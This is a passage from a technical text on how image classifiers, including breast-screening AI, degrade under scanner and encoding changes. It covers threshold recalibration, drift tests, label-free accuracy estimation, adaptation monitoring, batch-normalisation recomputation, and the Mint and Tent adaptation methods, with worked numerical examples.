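Moving the threshold exactly restores the old decisions if the upgrade changed the scores but kept their order. Suppose each old score *s* becomes h(s), where a larger *s* always gives a larger h(s). A threshold of h(t) on the new scores then picks out the same women as *t* did on the old ones. For the two-pixel detector described earlier, moving the threshold from 0 to −0.5 would have corrected every decision after the change in pixel range, but no threshold could have undone the contrast reversal.

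Researchers usually measure how well a model ranks cases with a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. For every score threshold, the curve plots the share of cancers found against the share of healthy women wrongly recalled. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy woman. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. A change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the AUC the same.

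Mia's AUC was 0.95, but this figure combines screens from before and after the upgrade, so it does not show whether the upgrade only shifted the scores or also made the ranking worse. A shift alone can lower a pooled AUC. For example, three healthy women might score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a woman with cancer 0.4. If an upgrade adds 0.25 to every score, four similar women scanned afterwards get 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. The ranking is perfect within each group, but in the pooled data the first woman with cancer scores below two healthy women from the second group. Only 10 of the 12 pairs of one healthy woman and one woman with cancer are in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 0.83.

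A pooled AUC can also miss a real drop in performance after an upgrade. In the Scottish data, only 66 of the 450 cancers and 10,190 of the 55,466 other screens came after the upgrade. About 70% of the pairs behind the AUC therefore compare two women scanned before it, and only 2.7% compare two women scanned after it. If Mia had ranked the later women at random among themselves, those pairs alone would have lowered the AUC by little more than 0.01. Separate ROC curves for the two versions would show the upgrade's effect better, although the second would be imprecise with only 66 cancers.

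### Google's threshold change in London

A second study found a higher recall rate on the same scanner model. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI on mammograms from 115,973 women at five services of the National Health Service (NHS), mostly from 2015 and 2016. The AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on Hologic's older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those scanned on the Selenia Dimensions. Different women were scanned on each model, so the scanner may not explain the whole difference.

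Between November 2023 and February 2024, the researchers ran the AI on 9,266 new screens at 12 London sites, without letting it influence care. They had used historical data to set a threshold for each of the two services. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling far more women than the first human reader did, so they raised the thresholds.

| Service | AI recall, initial threshold | First reader, same period | AI recall, new threshold | First reader, same period |
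|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 narrowly met this target, but the AI's recall rate at service 2 remained more than 5 points above the first reader's.

The evidence that the model still ranked cases well is stronger here. With each breast counted as a separate case and a comparable definition of cancer, the AUC was 0.98 in both the historical and the new data. This supports fixing the problem by changing the threshold, although the new data contained only 73 cancers. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to compensate for moderate drift, but think large changes in how machines acquire images may require retraining.

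Between 2016 and 2023, the scanners changed, but human readers also became more selective, especially at service 2, and the mix of cases changed. Even within the London trial, cancers were more common after the threshold change than before it. The study therefore shows that the old thresholds no longer fitted, but it cannot show how much of the mismatch came from the images.

Recall rates and case mix also varied considerably from week to week, which makes a gradual drift hard to see. The 12 sites together found an average of fewer than ten cancers a week, so one extra missed cancer would lower that week's measured sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by more than 10 points. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. The Scottish service found 450 in three years, so at that rate it would need at least a year to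 collect enough.

Some outcomes take even longer to measure. In the historical data, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at the screening visit, but 54.1% when cancers found during the next 39 months were included. UK screening takes place every three years, so a full count of the cancers the AI missed isn't available until the next round. The London team therefore used the recall rate as a stand-in.

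However, a low recall rate can mean that the AI is missing cancers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three scanner models. The AI gives scores from 0 to 100, and the researchers first used a threshold of 23 for all three scanners. It flagged 5.0% of women on a Philips model, the lowest rate of the three, compared with 23.5% on a Siemens model. But it missed 12 of 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips machines, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens machines.

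Using a separate threshold for each machine model (16 for Philips, 37 for Siemens and 30 for the third model, from GE) reduced the share of flagged women from 18.6% to 12.7%. The AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machines. Blum and colleagues call its performance there poor and suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for AI. According to the AI's maker, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

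The evidence for a lost ranking on the Philips machines is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 84.6% for Philips, 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same data they used to test them, which biases all three figures somewhat upward.

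Other systems have ranked patients similarly well across machines. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* compares four AIs that predict future cancer from mammograms on which readers had found nothing. On 112,621 mammograms from a Philips site and a GE site, only one of the four AIs had a significantly different AUC on the two machines. AUC doesn't measure whether one threshold would suit both machines.

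### Matching the scores without diagnoses

If an upgrade has only shifted the scores, correcting them doesn't require knowing who has cancer. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) does this by matching percentiles. If 10% of the old scores were above 0.3 and 10% of the new scores are above 0.5, a new score of 0.5 becomes 0.3. The method converts scores this way along the whole range, so the old threshold applies again. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron.

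A classifier was trained on mammograms, and its threshold was set on Hologic images so that sensitivity and specificity were equal. On images from three other manufacturers, the AUC was largely maintained, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. The worst case was an IMS Giotto scanner, where Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.295. Matching the scores raised it to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE scanners, matching hardly changed the index, because the mismatch had traded sensitivity against specificity without reducing their sum, but it still restored most of the balance.

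Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update that sharpened the images. The model's balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted at once, and their correction method soon restored it. About 250 unlabelled cases from a new scanner were enough for the method to work well.

The correction gives the new scores the old distribution whatever caused the difference, so it would also remove part of any increase in scores caused by a genuine rise in cancer. If an upgrade had damaged the ranking, matching would return the recall rate to normal, but the model would still recall the wrong women.

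### Two-sample tests

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same distribution. It needs no diagnoses, so a hospital could apply it to an AI's recall recommendations as soon as they appear. We can try it on the Scottish data by comparing the month with the highest recall rate before the upgrade to the month with the lowest rate after it, a choice that makes the change harder to detect.

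| Month | Recall recommended | Recall not recommended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.7 | 183 | 1,199 | 1,382 |
| Version 1.8 | 79 | 253 | 332 |

Mia recommended recall for 262 of the 1,714 women, or 15.3%. If the upgrade made no difference, one would expect about 332 × 0.153 = 50.7 recalls in the second month, but there were 79. The chi-squared test calculates this expected count E for each of the four cells and adds up (O − E)²/E, where O is the observed count. The total here is 23.0. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a total above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

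Recall recommendations discard information, since scores of 0.01 and 0.25 can both mean "no recall". The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* uses the scores themselves. For every value *z*, it calculates what share of the old scores and what share of the new scores are at or below *z*. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

Suppose ten old scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.45, and ten new ones are 0.06, 0.11, 0.16, 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.66. At z = 0.15, 7/10 of the old scores and 2/10 of the new ones are at or below z. This is the largest gap at any z, so D = 0.5. With ten scores in each group, a gap at least this large arises by chance about 17% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a change. With 100 scores in each group, it would arise by chance less than once in a billion.

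For a model with several outputs, one can test each output separately. More tests mean more chances of a false alarm, so the *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With ten outputs and an overall limit of 5%, each test gets a limit of 0.5%.

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of applying such tests to pictures. They used two collections with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They altered the test pictures with noise, rotation, shifting and zooming, among other changes, and sometimes removed part of one class. The table gives the share of these changes that each method detected.

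| What the test compares | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixel values | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's chosen classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a second classifier trained to tell old pictures from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's output probabilities worked best, and the deployed model already produces them. This is probably partly because they require fewer tests. The classifier has only ten outputs, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and the Bonferroni correction for that many tests makes each one extremely strict.

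The researchers also tried *maximum mean discrepancy*, which tests all the numbers jointly. It takes the average similarity between pairs of old pictures, adds the average similarity between pairs of new ones, and subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. Overall, it had no clear advantage over testing each number separately.

A scanner upgrade affects every image from the machine, but the averages in the table include many cases in which only a tenth or half of the pictures were altered. When all the pictures were altered, tests on the output probabilities detected 64% of the changes with 100 pictures and 84% with 1,000. Weak noise remained hard to detect even with 10,000 pictures. Some changes leave the compared quantities exactly the same, so the tests cannot detect them however many pictures are used.

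### A detected change may be harmless

Rabanser and colleagues also found clear changes that did no damage. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects photographed from the other. The detection tests picked up the difference, but accuracy did not fall. The team also found an apparently harmless difference between the official training and test pictures in MNIST, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

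With large enough samples, a test will detect differences too small to matter, so a positive result should be followed by a check on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old pictures from new, select the pictures it most confidently calls new, and ask a person to label them. If the original model gets many of these wrong, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the pictures. That would make the check practical for photographs, which a person can label at a glance, but finding the correct label for a mammogram may require a biopsy or years of follow-up.

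### Estimating accuracy from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled images. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled source images. The method finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of these images fall below, say 0.7, to match the number of errors. These 100 images need not be the ones the model got wrong. If 250 of 1,000 new images then fall below 0.7, the method estimates an accuracy of 75%.

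The estimates were often close to the true accuracy. The table compares them with a simpler estimate, the model's average confidence after calibration on source images. Each figure is the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change in the pictures | Average confidence | Average Thresholded Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
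| ImageNet photographs, artificially corrupted | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificially corrupted | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Familiar animal classes, but new kinds of animal within them | 26.1 | 11.4 |

The method assumes that the share of images below the chosen confidence level still matches the share of wrong answers. Garg and colleagues prove that every method needs such an assumption. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data only if further assumptions fix the probability of each answer for every target input.

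Suppose mammograms with bright patches become more common. The cause could be that more women have tumours or that new software brightens healthy tissue. If both causes produced the same collection of images, no calculation on the images alone could distinguish them. A model that recalls women with bright patches would be mostly right in the first case and mostly wrong in the second.

Encoding changes can badly break the assumption. When Eastwood and colleagues swapped light and dark in their characters, average confidence would have overestimated the network's accuracy by about 65 points.

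Overall accuracy is also the wrong quantity to estimate for cancer screening. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the Scottish women, so a model that recalled nobody would be right more than 99% of the time while missing every one of those cancers.

### Monitoring a model that is still adapting

A hospital that ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week would expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. With test-time adaptation, the model also changes between tests. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a monitor that tracks the average error since deployment and raises an alarm only if that average becomes too high.

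The monitor calculates a lower limit for the average error, called a *confidence sequence*, that is designed to hold at every step at once. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit for the model's original error by more than a tolerance, usually 5 percentage points in these experiments. The researchers set the maximum chance of a false alarm at 20% over the whole period, however often somebody checks.

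With labels, the monitor can count errors directly. Without them, it counts the images on which the model is uncertain, meaning that its highest predicted probability is below a chosen level. The error rate can be written as

errors = uncertain − (uncertain but right) + (confident but wrong),

where each term is a share of all images. On target images, only the first term on the right is known. The monitor takes the second from labelled source data and leaves out the third. For example, suppose a model was uncertain but right on 8% of source images and is now uncertain about 45% of target images. The estimated lower limit is 45% − 8% = 37%, before an allowance for sampling error. If the original error was 20%, the alarm level is 25%, again before sampling error, and the monitor would raise an alarm.

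This lower limit is valid if the share of images that are "uncertain but right" rises by no more than the share that are "confident but wrong". The guarantee covers only false alarms. The calculation leaves out confident mistakes, so a model that makes many of them could perform badly without triggering an alarm.

Adaptation with a method such as Tent can also change how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. So at each step, Schirmer and colleagues run the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source images and reset the confidence threshold to the value that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Anyone using the monitor must keep labelled source images available after deployment.

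The researchers tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. On ImageNet photographs with severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four. It raised no alarm on unaltered photographs or on satellite images from later years, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. A test for any change in the model's confidence might have raised an alarm on the satellite images. When the researchers made Tent collapse by setting its learning rate far too high, the monitor detected the failure shortly afterwards.

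It worked less well for methods that adapt only the last layer, because these methods made the model's confidence too similar across images. Measuring how far an image's features lay from the nearest class's typical features worked better. Detection can also come too late for uses where a delay does more harm than a false alarm.

Checking whether the monitor's assumption holds on new data requires labels. The experiments had labels, and the assumption generally held for the adapted models, apart from slight violations in the first steps. It failed throughout for a frozen model on the severely noisy photographs.

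## Corrupted photographs: recomputing the normalisation statistics

An encoding change can make a network's normalisation statistics wrong. In 2020, several research groups reported that recomputing them on the new images recovers part of the lost accuracy. The method needs no labels and changes no other parameters. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately damaged photographs.

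### How ImageNet-C measures damage

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
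| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The 15 main corruptions each come in five severities, making 75 damaged versions of the photographs. Four other corruptions are available for choosing settings, and the rules discourage training on any of the main 15. Only some of the corruptions are strictly encoding changes, since snow and fog are part of the scene.

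Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. For a corruption *c*, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (model's error rates on *c*, summed over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed in the same way).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of a model's corruption errors over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is relative to AlexNet's errors and is not the percentage of pictures it misclassifies. For brightness, its corruption error is 57 and AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the pictures, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about 32%. For Gaussian noise, the corresponding figures are 80, 88.6% and 71%.

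Most of ResNet-50's advantage comes from its higher general accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared how much each model's error rate rises above its level on undamaged pictures. ResNet-50 scored 105 against AlexNet's 100, so it was slightly more sensitive to corruption. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out that researchers have prepared the pictures in slightly different ways, so small differences between published mCE figures mean little.

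### Batch normalisation and its stored statistics

ResNet-50 and most other convolutional networks of its generation use batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. It rescales each internal signal *x* in two steps:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β.

Here μ and σ² are the signal's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β during training. In a convolutional network, all of a filter's responses across the picture share one mean and one variance.

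During training, the network computes μ and σ² from the current batch, the group of pictures it processes together. After training, it uses fixed values that represent the whole training set. Ioffe and Szegedy fixed these values so that the answer for a picture would depend only on that picture. But when the input changes, the network still subtracts the training set's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

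Suppose a signal had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training. A value of 3 then becomes (3 − 2)/1 = 1. A new encoding doubles the signal and adds 1, so the 3 arrives as 7. The stored statistics turn it into

(7 − 2)/1 = 5,

which is far outside the range that the next layer usually received in training. On the new images the signal has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and with these statistics the result is

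(7 − 5)/2 = 1,

the original value.

### Which changes the new statistics cancel

The same calculation works for a change to the picture itself. Suppose every pixel value *v* becomes av + b, with the same positive gain *a* and the same offset *b* everywhere. A filter whose response used to be r = Σwᵢvᵢ now gives

r′ = Σwᵢ(avᵢ + b) = ar + bS,

where S is the sum of the filter's weights. The mean response changes from μ to aμ + bS, and the standard deviation changes from σ to aσ. Normalising with the new statistics gives

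(ar + bS − aμ − bS) / (aσ) = (r − μ)/σ,

exactly as before, apart from the negligible effect of ε. If batch normalisation directly follows the first convolution, all later layers receive their old inputs. The change from a 0-to-1 range to a −1-to-1 range is of this kind, with a = 2 and b = −1. So is ESA's satellite offset, provided that every image in the batch contains it.

The cancellation fails slightly at the edges of the picture. Convolutional networks usually surround a picture with zeros so that filters can be applied at its borders, and the encoding change doesn't alter these zeros. If a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights of 1/9, an offset of 0.3 raises its response by 0.3 inside the picture, but by only 0.2 along an edge, where three of the weights fall on the padding. Recomputing the statistics subtracts about 0.3 more everywhere, so the edge responses end up about 0.1 too low before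 division by the standard deviation. A gain without an offset doesn't cause this problem, because zero times any gain is still zero.

Contrast reversal means a = −1 and b = 1. The standard deviation is always positive, so dividing by it leaves every normalised response with the wrong sign. Giving the three colours different offsets does no harm, since each offset only adds a constant to the response. Different gains, however, change how much each colour contributes, and one mean and one variance per filter cannot undo this.

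Recomputing the statistics helps even less when the red and blue channels are swapped. A filter that responded only to red now responds only to blue. The new statistics restore the mean and variance of its output, but the output is now high for a blue sky and low for a tomato. Mirroring the picture exchanges left-leaning and right-leaning strokes. If the two are equally common, the mean and variance stay the same, so recomputing them has no effect. Rescaling also cannot restore information that clipping has removed.

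### What recomputing recovered on ImageNet-C

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues recomputed a trained ResNet-50's normalisation statistics separately for each corruption and severity, using all 50,000 unlabelled pictures. The mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The model is right on about 76% of undamaged pictures, so the new statistics recovered just under a third of the lost accuracy.

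Recomputing the statistics improved all 25 models tested from a standard software library, typically by around 10 points of mCE. It also helped models whose training had included altered pictures. The mCE of the best ResNet-50 of this kind fell from 53.6 to 45.4.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that differences in the signals' means and variances can explain most of the damage. They support this by showing that the distance between the new and stored statistics correlates well with the error rate. But correcting the statistics recovered only a third of the lost accuracy, and the distance also predicted the errors that remained. It may partly reflect how severe a corruption is, including damage that rescaling cannot repair.

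Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result at the same time in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*. They recomputed the statistics for each batch just before the model classified it. With batches of 100 pictures, their ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.3, compared with the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for an unadapted ResNet-50. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also found large gains. Nado and colleagues trace the technique to AdaBN, a 2016 method for moving models between collections of pictures.

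The correction has to start early in the network. When Nado and colleagues used recomputed statistics only in the last normalisation layer, the model did worse than when every layer used the stored statistics. This fits the derivation above, in which the mismatch enters at the first layer and later layers need no correction once it is removed.

### Blending old and new statistics

Statistics from a few pictures are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the stored ones. For a batch of *n* pictures, the blended values are

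μ = (N·μ_old + n·μ_new) / (N + n),

σ² = (N·σ²_old + n·σ²_new) / (N + n).

The blend counts the stored statistics as if they came from N extra pictures. In the earlier example, the old mean and variance were 2 and 1, and the new ones are 5 and 4. With N = 16 and n = 16 new pictures, the blend has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.5, so the value 7 becomes 2.2, which is closer to the correct 1 than the uncorrected 5. With 240 new pictures and the same N, the result is 1.1.

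The table shows the mCE of ResNet-50 for several combinations. Without any adaptation it is 76.7.

| Pictures in the batch (*n*) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

With one picture and little weight on the stored statistics, the model did worse than AlexNet, but when that weight was raised to N = 16, even one picture improved performance. Beyond about 32 pictures, the choice of N made little difference. For small batches, Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128. They chose their own N using the four extra corruptions, which required labelled pictures.

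### Small batches and batches of one class

Statistics from a small batch depend on the scenes in it as well as on the encoding. For example, a filter that responds to stripes might have a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A wildlife camera then sends a batch that contains only zebras, whose average response is 4 with the same standard deviation. Normalising a typical zebra's response with the stored statistics gives (4 − 2)/1 = 2, a clear sign of stripes. Using the batch's statistics instead gives (4 − 4)/1 = 0, the value for a picture with an average amount of stripes. The network has lost evidence it needs, although the encoding never changed. Eastwood and colleagues encountered a related problem when cars were more common in their target data than in their source data.

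Schneider and colleagues tell users to shuffle the test images so that each batch contains a mix of classes. This is easy with a stored collection. But if a camera films the same animals for an hour, its images lack that mix, and waiting for other classes to appear delays the predictions.

One alternative is a running average of the statistics over many successive pictures. Schneider and colleagues report that this works nearly as well as using the full collection, even when pictures arrive one at a time. If the encoding keeps drifting, the average can gradually give less weight to older pictures. Nado and colleagues computed the statistics on the first batch of 500 pictures from each corruption and reused them for all later batches, which was only slightly worse than recomputing them every time. Fixed statistics also restore the property that Ioffe and Szegedy wanted, that the result for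 a picture depends only on that picture. If a hospital recomputed the statistics for each batch, a patient's result could depend on which other scans were in the batch.

Recomputing the statistics can also lower accuracy on uncorrupted photographs. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, it reduced the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0% to 58.3%. Schneider and colleagues found that such losses shrink towards zero as the batch grows, so they probably come from noisy estimates of the statistics.

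The pictures in a batch also need to be changed in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all corruptions and severities together, recomputing the statistics barely lowered the error rate, from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues found that it still brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy with up to 19 corruptions mixed together. The results suggest that new statistics can make a model less overconfident on mixed pictures without making it right much more often. In a hospital with two scanner models, each would need its own statistics.

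Very large training sets reduced the benefit too. New statistics improved the mCE of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, from 66.6 to 56.7 when the model was trained only on ImageNet. They made almost no difference to a version first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures (51.7 to 51.6), and made a bigger version worse (45.7 to 47.3). Nado and colleagues saw a similar failure in a model trained on 300 million additional pictures. They suggest that such collections already contain many pictures resembling the corrupted ones, in which case the stored statistics would be better than new ones from a small batch.

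### Why layer normalisation has nothing to recompute

Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, developed for networks that process sequences. Batch normalisation compares one signal across many pictures. Layer normalisation compares the different signals in one layer for a single input. If the layer's signals are a₁ to a_H, it computes

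μ = (a₁ + … + a_H)/H,

σ = √(((a₁ − μ)² + … + (a_H − μ)²)/H),

and replaces each aᵢ with (aᵢ − μ)/σ, followed by a learned gain and offset for each signal. In a vision transformer, this happens separately for the vector of each patch. The calculation is identical in training and afterwards and works for a single picture, so there are no stored means and variances that could go out of date. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this a key advantage over batch normalisation.

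Layer normalisation doesn't protect the model from every change in brightness or contrast. Ba and colleagues show that multiplying an input by a constant leaves the result unchanged, but adding a constant does not. Suppose three signals are 1, 2 and 3, which normalise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the input doubles all three signals and gives the same result. Suppose also that the weights that produce the first signal add up to 3, and those that produce each of the other two add up to 0. Raising every input value by 1 then changes the signals to 4, 2 and 3, which normalise to 1.22, −1.22 and 0, so the first signal goes from the lowest to the highest.

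In a vision transformer, normalisation does not completely cancel even a simple gain, because the gain multiplies the patch's content but not the position code that the model adds before the first normalisation. This changes their relative sizes.

Schneider and colleagues tested a related method, group normalisation, which also uses only the current picture but normalises groups of channels separately. A ResNet-50 trained this way had an mCE of 72.4, which is better than batch normalisation with stored statistics (76.7) but worse than batch normalisation with new ones (62.2). The researchers suspect that corrupted pictures shift the signals in these networks too, but that the mismatch is in the ordinary parameters, where it is harder to correct.

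If nobody knows how to convert the pictures back to the old encoding, adjusting the learned gains and offsets in the normalisation layers is a convenient way to correct the model, because they are few compared with its other parameters. Adjusting them requires an objective, whereas the means and variances can be measured directly.

### Adjusting CLIP with Mint

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) studied such a correction for CLIP, a 2021 model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". It then chooses the description whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

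Bao and colleagues found that corruption makes the embeddings of different pictures more alike. They measured the variance between classes, or how far the average embedding of each class lies from the overall average. Across 76 versions of CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this variance correlated with accuracy at 0.98.

Their explanation is that CLIP's embeddings also represent the corruption. An embedding has a fixed length, so a component shared by all foggy pictures leaves less room for what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In a simplified model with two classes, the variance between them is

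m / (m + k + s²(d + u)),

where *m* is the strength of the features that separate the classes, *k* is that of other content such as backgrounds, and *s* is the severity. The last two letters stand for the corruption's effects, with *d* for the part common to all pictures and *u* for random noise. With m = 4, k = 4, d = 6 and u = 2, the variance is 0.5 without corruption, 0.25 at severity 1 and 0.1 at severity 2.

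Mint tries to reverse this loss in four steps.

1. CLIP classifies the incoming pictures, and Mint treats its answers as provisional labels.
2. Mint updates running averages of the embeddings, one for each provisional class and one for all pictures.
3. It adjusts the gains and offsets of the layer normalisation once, in the direction that increases the variance between the provisional classes. A running average of these directions over all batches makes the adjustment less noisy.
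4. It moves the embeddings of the descriptions towards the average picture embeddings of their classes, and then gives its final answers.

The table shows average accuracy at the highest severity. Bao and colleagues adapted CLIP to each corruption separately.

| Test set | CLIP version | Unadapted | Mint, one picture at a time | Mint, batches of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ViT-B/32 | 59.0% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
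| CIFAR-100-C | ViT-B/16 | 35.8% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-L/14 | 39.6% | 45.8% | 47.0% |

The best of the other adaptation methods tested reached 43.9% on ImageNet-C. Mint raised accuracy there from 35.1% to 48.9% for changed contrast and from 42.2% to 54.6% for JPEG compression, but only from 27.4% to 33.0% for Gaussian noise. Unadapted CLIP's 39.6% is close to the 39.2% of Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50, but CLIP faced a harder test, because the ResNet-50 figure is an average over all five severities.

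The variance between the true classes also rose after adaptation, as did accuracy. This is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation alone, although Mint also changes the embeddings of the descriptions, which could improve accuracy by itself.

Mint depends on the model's own guesses, as does entropy minimisation, which adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident. Bao and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that a small adjustment reduces the influence of the shared corruption. They also prove that it strengthens the features that separate the classes if the guesses depend more on those features than on backgrounds or noise. Mint restores CLIP's original image parameters after every batch to limit the damage from a bad adjustment, but it keeps the running averages, so any wrong guesses continue to affect them.

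## Updating the model on its own predictions, and why it can collapse

Recomputing the normalisation statistics recovered just under a third of the accuracy that ResNet-50 lost on corrupted photographs. Recovering more usually means changing the model's parameters. Without labels, the changes have to improve some other quantity, and a popular choice is the model's own confidence. This can work well on pictures with one kind of corruption, but if the updates continue over a longer or more varied stream of pictures, accuracy can fall almost to zero.

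### How Tent updates a model

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The method, also called Tent (short for "test entropy"), processes a stream of unlabelled pictures batch by batch.

1. The model classifies a batch, using normalisation statistics computed from that batch.
2. Tent calculates the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class *c*. The result is 0 if one class has all the probability, and ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 if 1,000 classes share it equally.
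3. It works out how the batch's average entropy would change with each learned gain γ and offset β in the normalisation layers.
4. It moves each of them a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy: γ becomes γ − η ∂H/∂γ, and β becomes β − η ∂H/∂β, where η is the learning rate.
5. The next batch arrives, and the model classifies it with the new gains and offsets.

All other parameters stay frozen. The gains and offsets make up less than 1% of the total. When Wang and colleagues updated every parameter instead, the model never performed better than it did without any updates.

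Suppose a model classifies pictures as cats or dogs using a single normalised signal x̂. Its score is z = γx̂ + β, and the probability of "cat" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Currently, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, and a batch contains two pictures with signals of 1 and −1. Their scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so the model classifies the first as a cat with 81.8% confidence and the second as a dog with 62.2% confidence.

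With two classes, the entropy changes with the score at a rate of −z·p(1 − p), which is −0.224 for the first picture and +0.118 for the second. Averaging over the batch gives

∂H/∂γ = (−0.224 × 1 + 0.118 × (−1)) / 2 = −0.171,

∂H/∂β = (−0.224 + 0.118) / 2 = −0.053.

With a learning rate of 1, γ rises to 1.171 and β to 0.553. (Tent's actual rate on ImageNet is 0.00025.) The confidences rise to 84.9% and 65.0%, and the average entropy falls from 0.569 to 0.536. If the second picture had really shown a cat, the update would have been the same, and the model would have become more confident in a mistake.

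### Why confidence often goes with accuracy

Wang and colleagues found that, on corrupted photographs in 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and entropy rose with the severity of the corruption. Lower entropy also goes with higher accuracy in newer models. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of −0.93 between the entropy of CLIP's predictions on a batch and its accuracy on that batch.

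One explanation assumes that pictures of the same class form clumps, with few pictures in between. If a model is uncertain about many pictures, its boundary between two classes probably runs through a clump. Making the predictions more confident pushes the boundary towards the gap between clumps, where it separates the classes better.

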